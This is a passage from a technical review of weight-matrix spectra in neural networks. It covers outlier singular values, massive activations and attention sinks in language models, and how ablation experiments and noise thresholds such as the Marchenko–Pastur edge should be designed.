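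The closest measurements on a language model concern its features rather than its weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared such dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with randomly placed vectors. The eigenvalues of the dictionary's covariance matrix followed a power law instead of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The slope was steepest in the middle of the model and was −0.47 at layer 12, where the hundredth eigenvalue was about a ninth of the first. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports steeper slopes, between −0.54 and −0.72.

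These dictionaries are clearly not random sets of directions, which counts against the first derivation as a description of all the features in a language model. But a noise-like bulk is still possible. Li and colleagues fitted the slope to the 100 largest eigenvalues, which could come from a few broad themes shared by many features, while thousands of rarer features remained spread out across the smaller eigenvalues. The directions also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, and a weight matrix need not use them all with equal strength.

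A real weight matrix is therefore plausibly a mixture, with common or shared structure in the outliers and many rare associations in the bulk. The image classifiers that stored wrong labels in random-looking directions are consistent with this. We can't tell from the spectrum alone how much of the bulk is associations and how much is noise.

### Evidence that could separate features from noise

Candidate directions taken from activations can reveal associations that don't show up in the spectrum, just as they can for single spikes below the BBP transition. Token embeddings could also supply candidate directions, without running the model.

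Sparse dictionaries supply many candidate directions, but these are imperfect. If they have an overlap of 0.7 with the true directions on both sides of the matrix, the correct output's score in the memory example falls from 13 standard deviations to about 6.4. With 16,000 candidates on each side, there are 256 million combinations, and the largest chance score among them is nearly 6. Moderate errors in the dictionary can therefore remove most of the correct score's margin over chance.

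The analysis can also be circular. If the output directions come from a dictionary trained on the layer's own output, they will match what the matrix does to its inputs even when the matrix is random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) demonstrates part of the problem. Multiplying sparse features by a random matrix preserves their superposition, so a sparse autoencoder can find apparently meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing. It would be safer to take the output directions from elsewhere, such as the final output matrix, and to repeat the analysis with a random matrix in place of the trained one.

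A further check is to train the network again from a different random seed and compare connections that have the same meaning in both networks, such as the effect of one input token on one output token. Comparing singular values won't help, because two matrices full of hidden features would both follow the noise law.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a toy model from different seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Superposition creates accidental connections, which they call interference weights, between features whose directions overlap. The useful connections were strong in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured, but they still didn't agree between the copies the way the useful connections did. The note is informal, and Olah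 et al. ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

In the memory example, training a second network from a different seed could rule out nearly all the false matches. The 100,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs form 10 billion possible pairs. About 317,000 of the wrong pairs would score above 4 standard deviations by chance in one network, but only about 10 would do so in both. This assumes that the networks learn the same associations and that their errors are independent.

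A small effect in an ablation doesn't show that the removed part was noise. In the memory example, removing the smaller half of the singular values takes away only about 11% of the sum of their squares, even though everything in that half was learned. The correct outputs still score around 12 standard deviations, and the matrix recalls every pair. Keeping only the smaller half is more informative. The correct output then scores a little over 4 standard deviations, and the matrix recalls roughly 40% of the pairs, compared with 1 in 100,000 by chance.

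Olah and colleagues also used a finer ablation to separate useful connections from interference, deleting one connection at a time and measuring the change in the loss. This is practical in a toy model, but the number of connections grows as the square of the number of features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead tries to split the weights into simple components, most of which can be removed on any given input without affecting the output. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the correct components are single columns, one for each feature. Unlike singular vectors, these components don't have to be perpendicular, so they can represent features in superposition.

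No published study appears to have directly tested whether the bulk of a language model's weight matrix stores associations. Such a test would remove the outlier singular values and check whether the remaining matrix links known input and output directions more strongly than expected by chance. The control would be a matrix with the same singular values but random singular vectors, which contains no associations. Until someone runs this test, a Marchenko–Pastur bulk in a language model is compatible with both leftover noise and a large store of weak associations.

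## Large outliers in language-model weights and dominant residual-stream dimensions

A matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream has a row or column of weights for each residual-stream dimension. If the weights in one row or column are larger than the rest, the matrix can have an outlier singular value even when those weights are random. Language models have a few dimensions with unusually large activations, and the most extreme of these activations carry almost no information about the text. A large singular value in these models is therefore weak evidence of an interpretable feature.

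### How one large dimension makes an outlier

Take a square noise matrix and multiply the weights on one dimension by $k$. For Gaussian weights, this has the same effect as adding a second, independent set of random weights to that dimension, $\sqrt{k^2-1}$ times the usual size, because variances add. The result is ordinary noise plus a spike of strength $\theta = \sqrt{k^2-1}$. The BBP formulas then give an outlier at

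$$s = \theta + \frac{1}{\theta} = \frac{k^2}{\sqrt{k^2-1}}$$

provided that $\theta$ is above 1, which means $k > \sqrt{2}$.

| $k$ | Outlier (edge at 2) | Share of the singular vector's squared length on that one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | none | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.01 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.96 |

Once $k$ reaches 2, the singular vector on the residual-stream side points mostly along a single coordinate. The matching singular vector on the other side points mostly along the vector of enlarged weights, which are random in this example, so neither singular vector contains anything worth interpreting.

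The threshold for $k$ depends on the shape of the matrix. If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions and the matrix has $w$ weights for each, $k$ must exceed $\sqrt{1+\sqrt{d/w}}$. This threshold is 1.73 for the key matrix of LLaMA-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 weights for each, and 1.22 for the down projection of LLaMA-3.2-1B, with 2,048 dimensions and 8,192 weights for each.

A single very large weight can also produce an outlier singular value, whose left and right singular vectors each lie close to a coordinate axis. In that down projection, the weight would have to be about 64 standard deviations from zero. A weight of 40 standard deviations wouldn't show up in the spectrum, so it helps to list the largest entries as well.

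Before measuring $k$, one should account for normalization. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size and then multiply each dimension by a learned scale factor. If that factor is small, the next matrix needs large weights for that dimension to have much effect. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports a factor of 0.26 for dimension 381 in BERT's ninth layer, compared with an average of 0.83. Weights 3.2 times the usual size in the next matrix would only cancel this difference. Multiplying the scale factors into the next matrix removes the ambiguity.

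### From BERT's outlier parameters to massive activations

Kovaleva and colleagues flagged a dimension when its normalization scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two such dimensions, 308 and 381. Setting their scales and biases to zero in every layer, 48 parameters in all, raised the loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. For RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Doing the same to random pairs of dimensions had almost no effect.

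The two BERT dimensions also had unusually large weights in the output matrix of each layer's feed-forward block. A spectral analysis would have picked up these large weights, but in preliminary experiments, zeroing the linear layers' weights at the outlier positions made no significant difference. The model depended instead on the normalization parameters.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied "rogue dimensions", which dominate the cosine similarity between activations. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, one dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random words. In the final layer, the top dimension had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

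Yet the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones whose removal most changed the model's predictions. This may be compatible with the BERT result, because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed dimensions one layer at a time, near the end of the network. Kovaleva and colleagues also found little damage when they disabled the outliers only in the last layer.

Cosine similarity between singular vectors can also mistakenly suggest a shared feature when two matrices only have large weights on the same dimension. For example, if two unrelated matrices both have weights of twice the usual size on one dimension, each has an outlier singular value whose vector lies mostly on that dimension. The cosine between the two vectors is then about 0.67 in magnitude.

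The extremes are greater in larger models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports activations of up to about 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a short text's hidden state were this large. They occurred in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

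Setting these four activations to zero where they first appeared reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they act as constants, so they can't encode what a particular text is about.

Massive activations are also distinct from "outlier features", which are dimensions with moderately large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B, and these did not include dimensions 1415 and 2533, where the massive activations occur.

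Changing a single parameter on one of these dimensions can severely damage a model's predictions. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations in dimensions 2100 and 4743. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting one normalization scale factor at dimension 2100 to its initial value raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.9 to more than 83,000.

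In 2024, Yu and colleagues traced massive activations to a few "super weights" in down projections. Weights that a model needs are not necessarily good places to store new knowledge. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), training only the 8,192 largest super weights of OLMo-7B cut its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 73.3% to about 25%, which is chance level.

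### Why the values are large, and why they lie on coordinates

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models and explains much of where they come from. One or two early blocks, mostly feed-forward ones, write the extreme values into the residual stream. The values persist because later blocks only add to the stream, and their additions to these dimensions are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end of the network, another one or two blocks cancel the extreme values by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

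The first token produces massive activations almost regardless of its content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of LLaMA 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, and 31,887 of them produced massive activations. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the text. That map pushes the token towards the direction that triggers the feed-forward block.

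Massive activations help produce attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Normalization shrinks everything except the few extreme dimensions, so different first tokens become nearly the same vector. Their keys are then nearly constant, and attention heads can learn to direct unneeded attention to those tokens. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the sinks begin in the layer immediately after the one that creates the massive activations.

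This arrangement is useful to the model but not essential. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with these results:

| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio (how common sinks are) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
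| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks can survive without massive activations, as they did in the variant with the bounded function. Training only on later positions produced few sinks but made the massive activations ten times as large. An explicit gate removed most of the sinks and massive activations, which suggests that sinks are a learned substitute for switching an attention head off. Perplexity barely changed in any of these cases. An activation can thus be critical in one trained model even though a similar model does about as well without it.

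None of this explains why the extreme values fall on single coordinates. A model could compute the same function with its residual stream rotated, which would spread each large value over thousands of coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated this in a 200-million-parameter model by measuring the kurtosis of the activations, which is 3 for Gaussian values and higher when a few values are extreme. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

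They then replaced the normalization with one that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. Next, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, but the extreme values lined up with the coordinates used inside the layers, and the residual stream had none. With a different rotation at every read and write, the extreme values almost disappeared.

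Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that the optimizer Adam, which AdamW extends, causes the dominant residual-stream dimensions, but they did not prove it. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the coordinate system used for the weights. As the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards does not change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does change the one that Adam produces.

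*From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam computes its running averages. Training with OrthoAdam sharply reduced the kurtosis and effectively eliminated the outliers.

The optimizer and the architecture probably explain different parts of the phenomenon. Adam makes it easy for large values to concentrate in single coordinates, while normalization and the lack of a gate make a large constant useful to the model. Adam alone is not enough to produce the effect, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues used AdamW and still removed nearly all of it by changing the architecture.

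The shape of a singular vector depends partly on the optimizer, which complicates tests of singular vectors because these tests depend on the coordinates. A spread-out vector is not by itself evidence of a meaningful feature.

### Persistent dimensions in attention weights

Dewage and colleagues looked for large dimensions directly in the attention matrices. For each matrix, they computed the length of the vector of weights on every residual-stream dimension and flagged those more than four standard deviations above the average. They called a dimension persistent if the same kind of matrix had it flagged in at least three layers. Their study covers 11 transformers, but the counts of persistent dimensions cover only six:

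| Matrix | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | OPT-125M | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 3 | 8 | 15 | 21 | 33 | 87 |
| Key | 7 | 10 | 17 | 51 | 52 | 98 |
| Value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Attention output | 2 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 43 |
| Distinct dimensions | 11 | 11 | 24 | 52 | 54 | 164 |

In LLaMA-2-7B, dimension 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12, the attention-output matrices of 13 and one value matrix. Dimension 1512 stands out in the attention-output matrix of every layer but in only three query and two key matrices, so attention writes to it strongly but seldom reads from it with large weights.

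Chance can't explain this persistence. In a 4,096 by 4,096 noise matrix, the lengths vary by only about 1.1%. Roughly one such matrix in eight would have a dimension flagged by chance, but the same dimension would almost never be flagged in three layers.

A persistent dimension need not produce a spectral outlier. In pure noise, a dimension is flagged at $k \approx 1.04$, far below the $\sqrt{2}$ needed for an outlier in a square matrix. Lengths vary more in real matrices, which raises the threshold for flagging, but one still has to measure $k$ to know whether a given dimension explains a given outlier.

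The positions agree closely with the earlier work on activations. BERT's 11 persistent dimensions include both 308 and 381, which would happen about once in 5,000 cases if the 11 positions were random. RoBERTa's dimension 588, flagged in the attention-output matrices of all 12 layers, also had outlying parameters in the study by Kovaleva and colleagues. The three dimensions that Dewage and colleagues list for LLaMA-2-7B include one of the model's two massive-activation dimensions, 2533, but not the other, 1415.

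The paper's noise-variance estimate and outlier percentages are less reliable. It estimates the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by $1 + 1/q$, which for a square noise matrix gives about a third of the true value. With this estimate and the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of pure noise would count as outliers. The paper reports between 34% and 38% for the square attention matrices of the LLaMA models, so most of those outliers could be noise. This may explain much of the conflict with Staats and colleagues over Llama's attention-output matrices.

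The paper's table of unusually large individual weights also seems to contain the wrong numbers. The total for LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, 48,599, is the average number of spectral outliers per layer multiplied by 32. For LLaMA-3-8B, the table lists 49,133 large query weights, but the paper's ablation removes 883,337. The persistent dimensions don't depend on either calculation.

### Where weight spikes and activation outliers are linked

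The best evidence that particular weights cause massive activations comes from feed-forward blocks. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced these activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B to a single input dimension, 894, of the second layer's feed-forward block. For a token that develops massive activations, the normalized input was 8.8 on that dimension and below 2 in magnitude on every other.

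Random, heavy-tailed inputs to the block produced massive activations when their largest value was moved to dimension 894, but not when it was moved to dimension 0 or 1742. This difference comes from the block's weights. The block multiplies the outputs of its gate and up projections, so its output grows as the square of a large input. For dimension 894, nearly all of this growth passes through one hidden neuron, so the output points almost exactly along that neuron's column of the down projection (column 1417), which has a few extreme entries.

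This account differs from that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who assumed that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models. In both accounts, the cause is unusual down-projection weights, and neither account depends on a singular value decomposition.

Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, tested the connection between large activations and singular values in three vision models. They split the largest activation in a layer into the contributions of the singular directions and measured how much of the total magnitude came from the top few. In layer 9 of SigLIP2, the most extensively trained of the three models, the top three directions contributed 99%. They contributed 6% in layer 1 of the same model and at most 19% in the CLIP layers.

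A large singular value produces an extreme activation only when the input also points along the corresponding singular vector. In layer 9 of SigLIP, the largest singular value was 7.6, close to the 8.2 in the same layer of SigLIP2, but the top three singular directions contributed only 14% of SigLIP's largest activation. When Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 with a penalty on its largest singular values, the extreme activations shrank substantially, which supports a causal link between the two in that model.

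Activations can also shape weights. Weight updates reflect correlations among the inputs, so a direction shared by most inputs tends to appear in the weights. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) compared the top singular vector of feed-forward weights with the dominant direction of their average inputs over 12 layers. The cosine between them rose early in training and generally lay between 0.6 and 1. The paper's theory of how this alignment grows applies to a simplified one-layer transformer.

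For the attention matrices, the link remains an assumption because Dewage and colleagues measured weights but not activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the second layer's feed-forward block creates the massive activation on dimension 2533, and the query and key matrices only take it as input, so their large weights can't be its source. Those weights may be a response to the activation, or they may compensate for small normalization factors. The matching dimension numbers show that the two phenomena are related, but not which explanation is right.

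### Sorting a spike

The following checks separate the common kinds of spike. The first two need only the weights, once the normalization factors have been multiplied in.

1. For a mean offset, subtract the mean of the matrix, then the row and column means, and recompute the singular values. An outlier that disappears came from an offset (the section on null models has the calculation).
2. For coordinate scale, find the dimension with the largest component in the residual-stream singular vector and compute its $k$. Then shuffle the weights within each dimension separately, which keeps each dimension's scale but destroys any pattern across dimensions. If an outlier of similar size remains on the same coordinate, scale alone explains it.
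3. For token frequency, project each token's embedding, or its average activation at that layer, onto the singular vector and correlate the results with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Use singular vectors from the bulk as a control. If tokens of equal frequency hardly differ, the direction mainly tracks frequency.
4. For an attention sink, run the model on a few hundred varied texts and compare the projections of first tokens and punctuation with those of other tokens. A sink direction has huge, nearly constant values on the former. Replacing those values with their average should do no harm, while setting them to zero should.
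5. For a distributed feature, look for positive evidence among ordinary tokens. The projection should vary with some identifiable aspect of the content, including on texts not used to find it, and changing it should alter the model's predictions accordingly.

The frequency check is worthwhile because outlier dimensions in earlier models were linked to token frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) examined these dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a high correlation between their magnitude in a token's representation and how often the token occurred in training.

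A spike can belong to several of these kinds. For example, dimension 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B has both large attention weights and a massive activation, so a spike along it could pass both the scale check and the sink check. A spike that fails the first four checks may still not be a feature, because its singular vector may mix several learned directions or be mostly noise.

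## Removing the bulk to see whether the model needs it

Ablation tests more directly whether the network uses a given direction, which comparing weights with a null model can't establish. But the result depends heavily on how much the researcher removes and what they compare the removal with.

### Designing the ablation

Removing one singular value from a full transformer has a negligible effect, as Staats and colleagues point out, so experiments remove groups of them. Comparing the effects of removing equal numbers of outliers and bulk values is biased towards finding that outliers matter. In a square matrix of pure noise, the largest tenth of the singular values holds 31% of the energy (the sum of the squared singular values), while the smallest tenth holds 0.08%. Removing the largest tenth would therefore change the layer's output far more than removing the smallest tenth, even though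 neither contains any learned structure.

Matching by energy is fairer because, if the inputs point in random directions, the energy removed determines the average squared change in the output. In the same noise matrix, matching the energy of the largest 10% of the singular values requires removing the smallest 71%. When the outliers hold most of the energy, the bulk doesn't contain enough to match them, but one can shrink the outliers partway instead of deleting them. Real inputs lie more along some directions than others, so it is better still to match removals by how much they change the layer's output on real data.

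It's worth testing removal both one layer at a time and in every layer at once. Removing directions from a single layer shows which layers the damage comes from, but other layers may compensate for the loss. Removing them from every layer prevents some of that compensation, but the errors build up, and later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

Loss is a more sensitive measure than accuracy, which changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. Accuracy also has a floor at chance level. On a test with four choices, where guessing scores 25%, a six-point fall from 35% to 29% removes 60% of the model's advantage over guessing.

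An ablation measures what the existing network depends on, unless the network is retrained afterward, in which case it measures whether the remaining weights can learn to do without the missing part. The two results can differ a lot. In BERT, the smallest singular values can seem important or unimportant depending on whether one removes them before or after fine-tuning (see the next section).

### Image classifiers and memorized labels

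In their 2022 paper, Staats and colleagues removed singular values from image classifiers, starting with the smallest, and recorded accuracy as the share removed increased. They tested their own networks and single layers of AlexNet and VGG19. Most of a layer's singular values could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and accuracy on new images depended only on the largest ones.

The result was different for networks trained on random labels. When the small network miniAlexNet was trained on correct labels, its accuracy on the training images held up until about 90% of the singular values in its second convolutional layer were removed. With random labels, accuracy dropped sharply once more than 30% were removed. The layer has the same shape in both networks, so the count-matching problem doesn't affect this comparison. But removing 30% is a substantial cut, because if the layer's flattened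 3,750 by 300 matrix were pure noise, the smallest 30% of its singular values would hold about 20% of the energy.

Ablation provides part of the evidence, mentioned at the start, that networks store memorized labels in intermediate singular values with random-looking vectors, but only if the researcher measures accuracy on the training images. The miniAlexNet trained on random labels reproduced the labels of 100% of its training images but classified only 10.2% of new images correctly, which is chance level for ten classes. Because accuracy on new images was already at chance, an ablation measured on them would have made every direction in the network look useless.

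The boundary between useful and removable directions also depends on how long training continues. Staats and colleagues trained a second set of fully connected networks for 500 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 100, with a different learning-rate schedule. Both sets fitted their training labels perfectly. In the networks with shuffled labels, however, accuracy on new images fell earlier in the removal after the longer training, and cutting small singular values no longer improved it at any point. Staats and colleagues suggest that learned structure and noise had mixed, leaving no clear boundary between them. (The section on cleaning weight matrices covers the improvements seen in the first set.)

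### Networks that depend on random directions

A drop in performance doesn't show that the removed directions were learned. The appendix to Staats and colleagues' transformer paper tests this with another network trained in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change. The network, which has three hidden layers of 512 units, reached 44% accuracy on new images, compared with 53% for the same architecture trained normally.

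Removing the smallest 20% of singular values from all three layers had a negligible effect on the normal network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's. Relative to its starting accuracy, the lazy network continued to do worse than the normal one until about 90% of the singular values had been removed, when both approached random guessing.

The removed singular values held little of the energy. Two of the three layers are square, and in a square noise matrix the smallest 20% of the singular values hold only about 0.7% of the energy. The first layer is 3,072 by 512, and there the smallest 20% hold about 10%, so much of the damage may have come from that layer. Ablating each layer separately would show whether it did.

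The network with two frozen layers, which fell to random guessing in the experiment described at the start, is a stronger control because training never changed those layers. Staats and colleagues also removed the same share of the sum of the singular values from the frozen and trained networks, so the comparison accounted for differences in the size of the singular values.

A random matrix spreads information about the input over all its directions, so removing many of them loses details that later layers use. A layer that has learned strong features concentrates the important information in a few directions, so the others can be removed. If removing a layer's small singular values makes the model perform worse, that can therefore be a sign that the layer has learned less.

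The same effect limits compression. Staats and colleagues found that removing larger portions of the random-looking spectrum significantly degraded BERT's performance, which they explain by comparison with the frozen layers. Their explanation is plausible, but BERT's bulk may also contain learned associations too weak to stand out, and this ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Ablations in Llama and Mistral models

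Dewage and colleagues tested which singular values matter in the attention matrices of larger language models. They called each singular value above their estimated noise edge an outlier and the rest bulk. In one experiment they removed all the outliers. In the others they removed randomly chosen bulk values, equal in number to 75% or 100% of the outliers in the same matrix. They did not retrain the models.

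The models were scored on three benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Chance accuracy is 0.25 on HellaSwag and MMLU and 0.5 on PIQA.

| Model and removal | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all outliers | 112,458 | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
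| LLaMA-1-7B, bulk (75%) | 139,423 | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 | 0.793 → 0.791 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, bulk (75%) | 139,754 | 0.760 → 0.737 | 0.458 → 0.358 | 0.790 → 0.773 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, bulk (100%) | 186,273 | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, bulk of attention-output matrices (100%) | 47,676 | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 | 0.812 → 0.797 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, bulk of value matrices (100%) | 7,013 | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

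Removing the outliers lowered Mistral-7B's scores almost to chance. Removing bulk values from all four kinds of attention matrix in LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 lowered MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points and scores on the other tests by much less. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers contain a dominant part of the learned structure, and that the bulk contains some secondary structure that matters more for tests of knowledge than for other tests.

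The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no model received both treatments on the same matrices. The treatments also remove very different amounts of energy. In LLaMA-2-7B, the outliers hold 79% to 88% of the energy, depending on the kind of matrix, while an equal number of randomly chosen bulk values holds only about 7% to 11%. Removing those bulk values still eliminated 62% of LLaMA-2's advantage over guessing on MMLU.

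The last row of the table is the most surprising. Removing 7,013 bulk values from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, an average of 219 of the 1,024 in each layer, reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. This removed about 15% of the energy in those matrices. Removing bulk values from the attention-output matrices removed about 8% of their energy and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 5.4 points, so energy alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that four query heads share each value head in this model.

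It's also unclear what the model lost. Its HellaSwag and PIQA scores remained far above chance. MMLU is usually scored by the letter of the chosen answer, whereas the other two tests compare whole continuations. The model might have kept much of its knowledge but lost the ability to match an answer to its letter. Scoring MMLU on the full text of the answers would test this. The result comes from a single random selection of bulk values, and Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller study would average over several.

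### Checking the threshold on pure noise

The outlier ablation depends on a threshold that is too low, as the previous section mentioned. Dewage and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the larger dimension divided by the smaller one and estimate the noise variance as

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\text{median}(s_i^2)}{1+\gamma}$$

The standard upper edge for squared singular values is then $\hat\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$. This is the same edge as the singular value threshold $\sigma(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})$ in *Biwhitening Reveals the Rank of a Count Matrix* (2021), with the smaller dimension absorbed into the variance. Applying the rule to a square matrix of pure noise, in units of the noise scale, gives the following:

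1. The median singular value is 0.808, so the median squared singular value is 0.653.
2. Since $\gamma = 1$, the rule divides this by 2 and gets a variance of 0.326. The true value is 1.
3. Multiplying by $(1+1)^2 = 4$ puts the squared edge at 1.31. The rule therefore flags every singular value above 1.14, although noise extends to 2.
4. The area of the quarter-circle density above 1.14 is 0.314, so 31% of the singular values count as outliers. They hold 72% of the energy.

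The error comes from the divisor, $1+\gamma$, which is the midpoint between the two squared edges rather than the median. The squared singular values of a square noise matrix cluster near zero, so half of them lie below 0.653, while the midpoint is 2. The formula is therefore about three times the exact median for square matrices, although Dewage and colleagues say that the two differ "slightly". Gavish and Donoho's estimate avoids this error by using the true median. *Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) proves that such an estimate converges to the true variance for a low-rank signal in noise.

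The same calculation works for other shapes:

| Matrix | $\gamma$ | Pure noise: outliers | Pure noise: energy | Reported outliers | Reported energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 1 | 31.4% | 72% | 37.1% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 1 | 31.4% | 72% | 34.0% | 79.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 4 | 13.4% | 25% | 21.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 6 | 10.0% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 18.2% |

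In LLaMA-1-7B, 34% to 37% of the singular values are outliers and they hold 80% to 89% of the energy, which is close to LLaMA-2's figures. The close match for Qwen2.5-1.5B also supports this form of the edge formula. If the formula used $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ instead of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, every singular value of a noise matrix of that shape would count as an outlier. The two versions are identical for square matrices, so the comparison between LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 doesn't depend on this choice.

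The largest singular values of LLaMA-2's query matrices hold considerably more energy than those of a noise matrix would, so the query matrices aren't pure noise. But the outlier counts mostly reflect the shape of the matrix. Dewage and colleagues report 6 to 27 times fewer outliers in value matrices when query heads share them, and suggest that the learned structure in those matrices is spread over many singular values. From LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B, the outlier count falls from 1,392 to 219, a factor of 6.4. For pure noise, the change in shape alone would reduce the count from about 1,290 to 138, a factor of more than 9.

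### How the correction changes the ablation

If all of Mistral-7B's attention matrices had been pure noise, the rule would still have flagged about 91,000 singular values, compared with the 112,458 that Dewage and colleagues removed. Their experiment therefore shows that Mistral can't function without roughly the largest third of its attention singular values, but not that the values it needs are the ones beyond the noise edge. A network with random attention matrices to which the other layers had adapted would probably fail the same test.

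The experiment would be easy to repeat with a better threshold. The cutoff on singular values should be 1.75 times higher for square matrices and about 17% higher for the key and value matrices of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. This would correct the formula, but learned directions can still shift the median, as discussed earlier.

The bulk ablations are more reliable, because a threshold that is too low puts some noise among the outliers but doesn't put outliers into the bulk. The bulk singular values removed from LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 were all below 57% of the corrected edge, an ordinary size for noise, and removing them still hurt the models. For LLaMA-3's value matrices, too, the correction strengthens the evidence that the model needs directions whose singular values look like noise.

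After the correction, the evidence better supports the conclusion that the bulk matters. The experiments don't show whether it matters because it contains learned structure or because later layers have adapted to noise.

### Removing only what training added

One way to address this ambiguity is to remove the changes made by training while leaving the earlier weights in place. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues, 2026) did this to study why networks lose old skills as they learn new ones. The study trained each of three networks on four tasks in sequence. A small network learned to imitate robot-arm movements, an image classifier learned four sets of classes, and GPT-2 learned English, mathematics, code and German.

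For each task, they took the difference $\Delta W$ between the weights after and before training on it. They then selected some singular directions of the later matrix and removed the part of the change that involved them:

$$\Delta W - (I-P_U)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_V)$$

Here $P_U$ and $P_V$ project onto the selected output and input directions. The second term is the part of the change that involves no selected direction, so subtracting it leaves the part that involves at least one. In one version they selected all the directions with singular values above or below the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, and in the other they selected the same number of directions at random from the bulk.

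Kallel and colleagues use the correct median to estimate the noise, and at initialization their fitted bulk contained nearly every singular value. Dewage and colleagues' threshold fails this check. At every stage in every network, undoing the changes outside the bulk harmed the newly learned task more than undoing the changes inside it. For the first task, the harm was at least ten times as great. When Kallel and colleagues rescaled the two removals to equal energy, the changes outside the bulk still mattered more in 11 of 12 stages.

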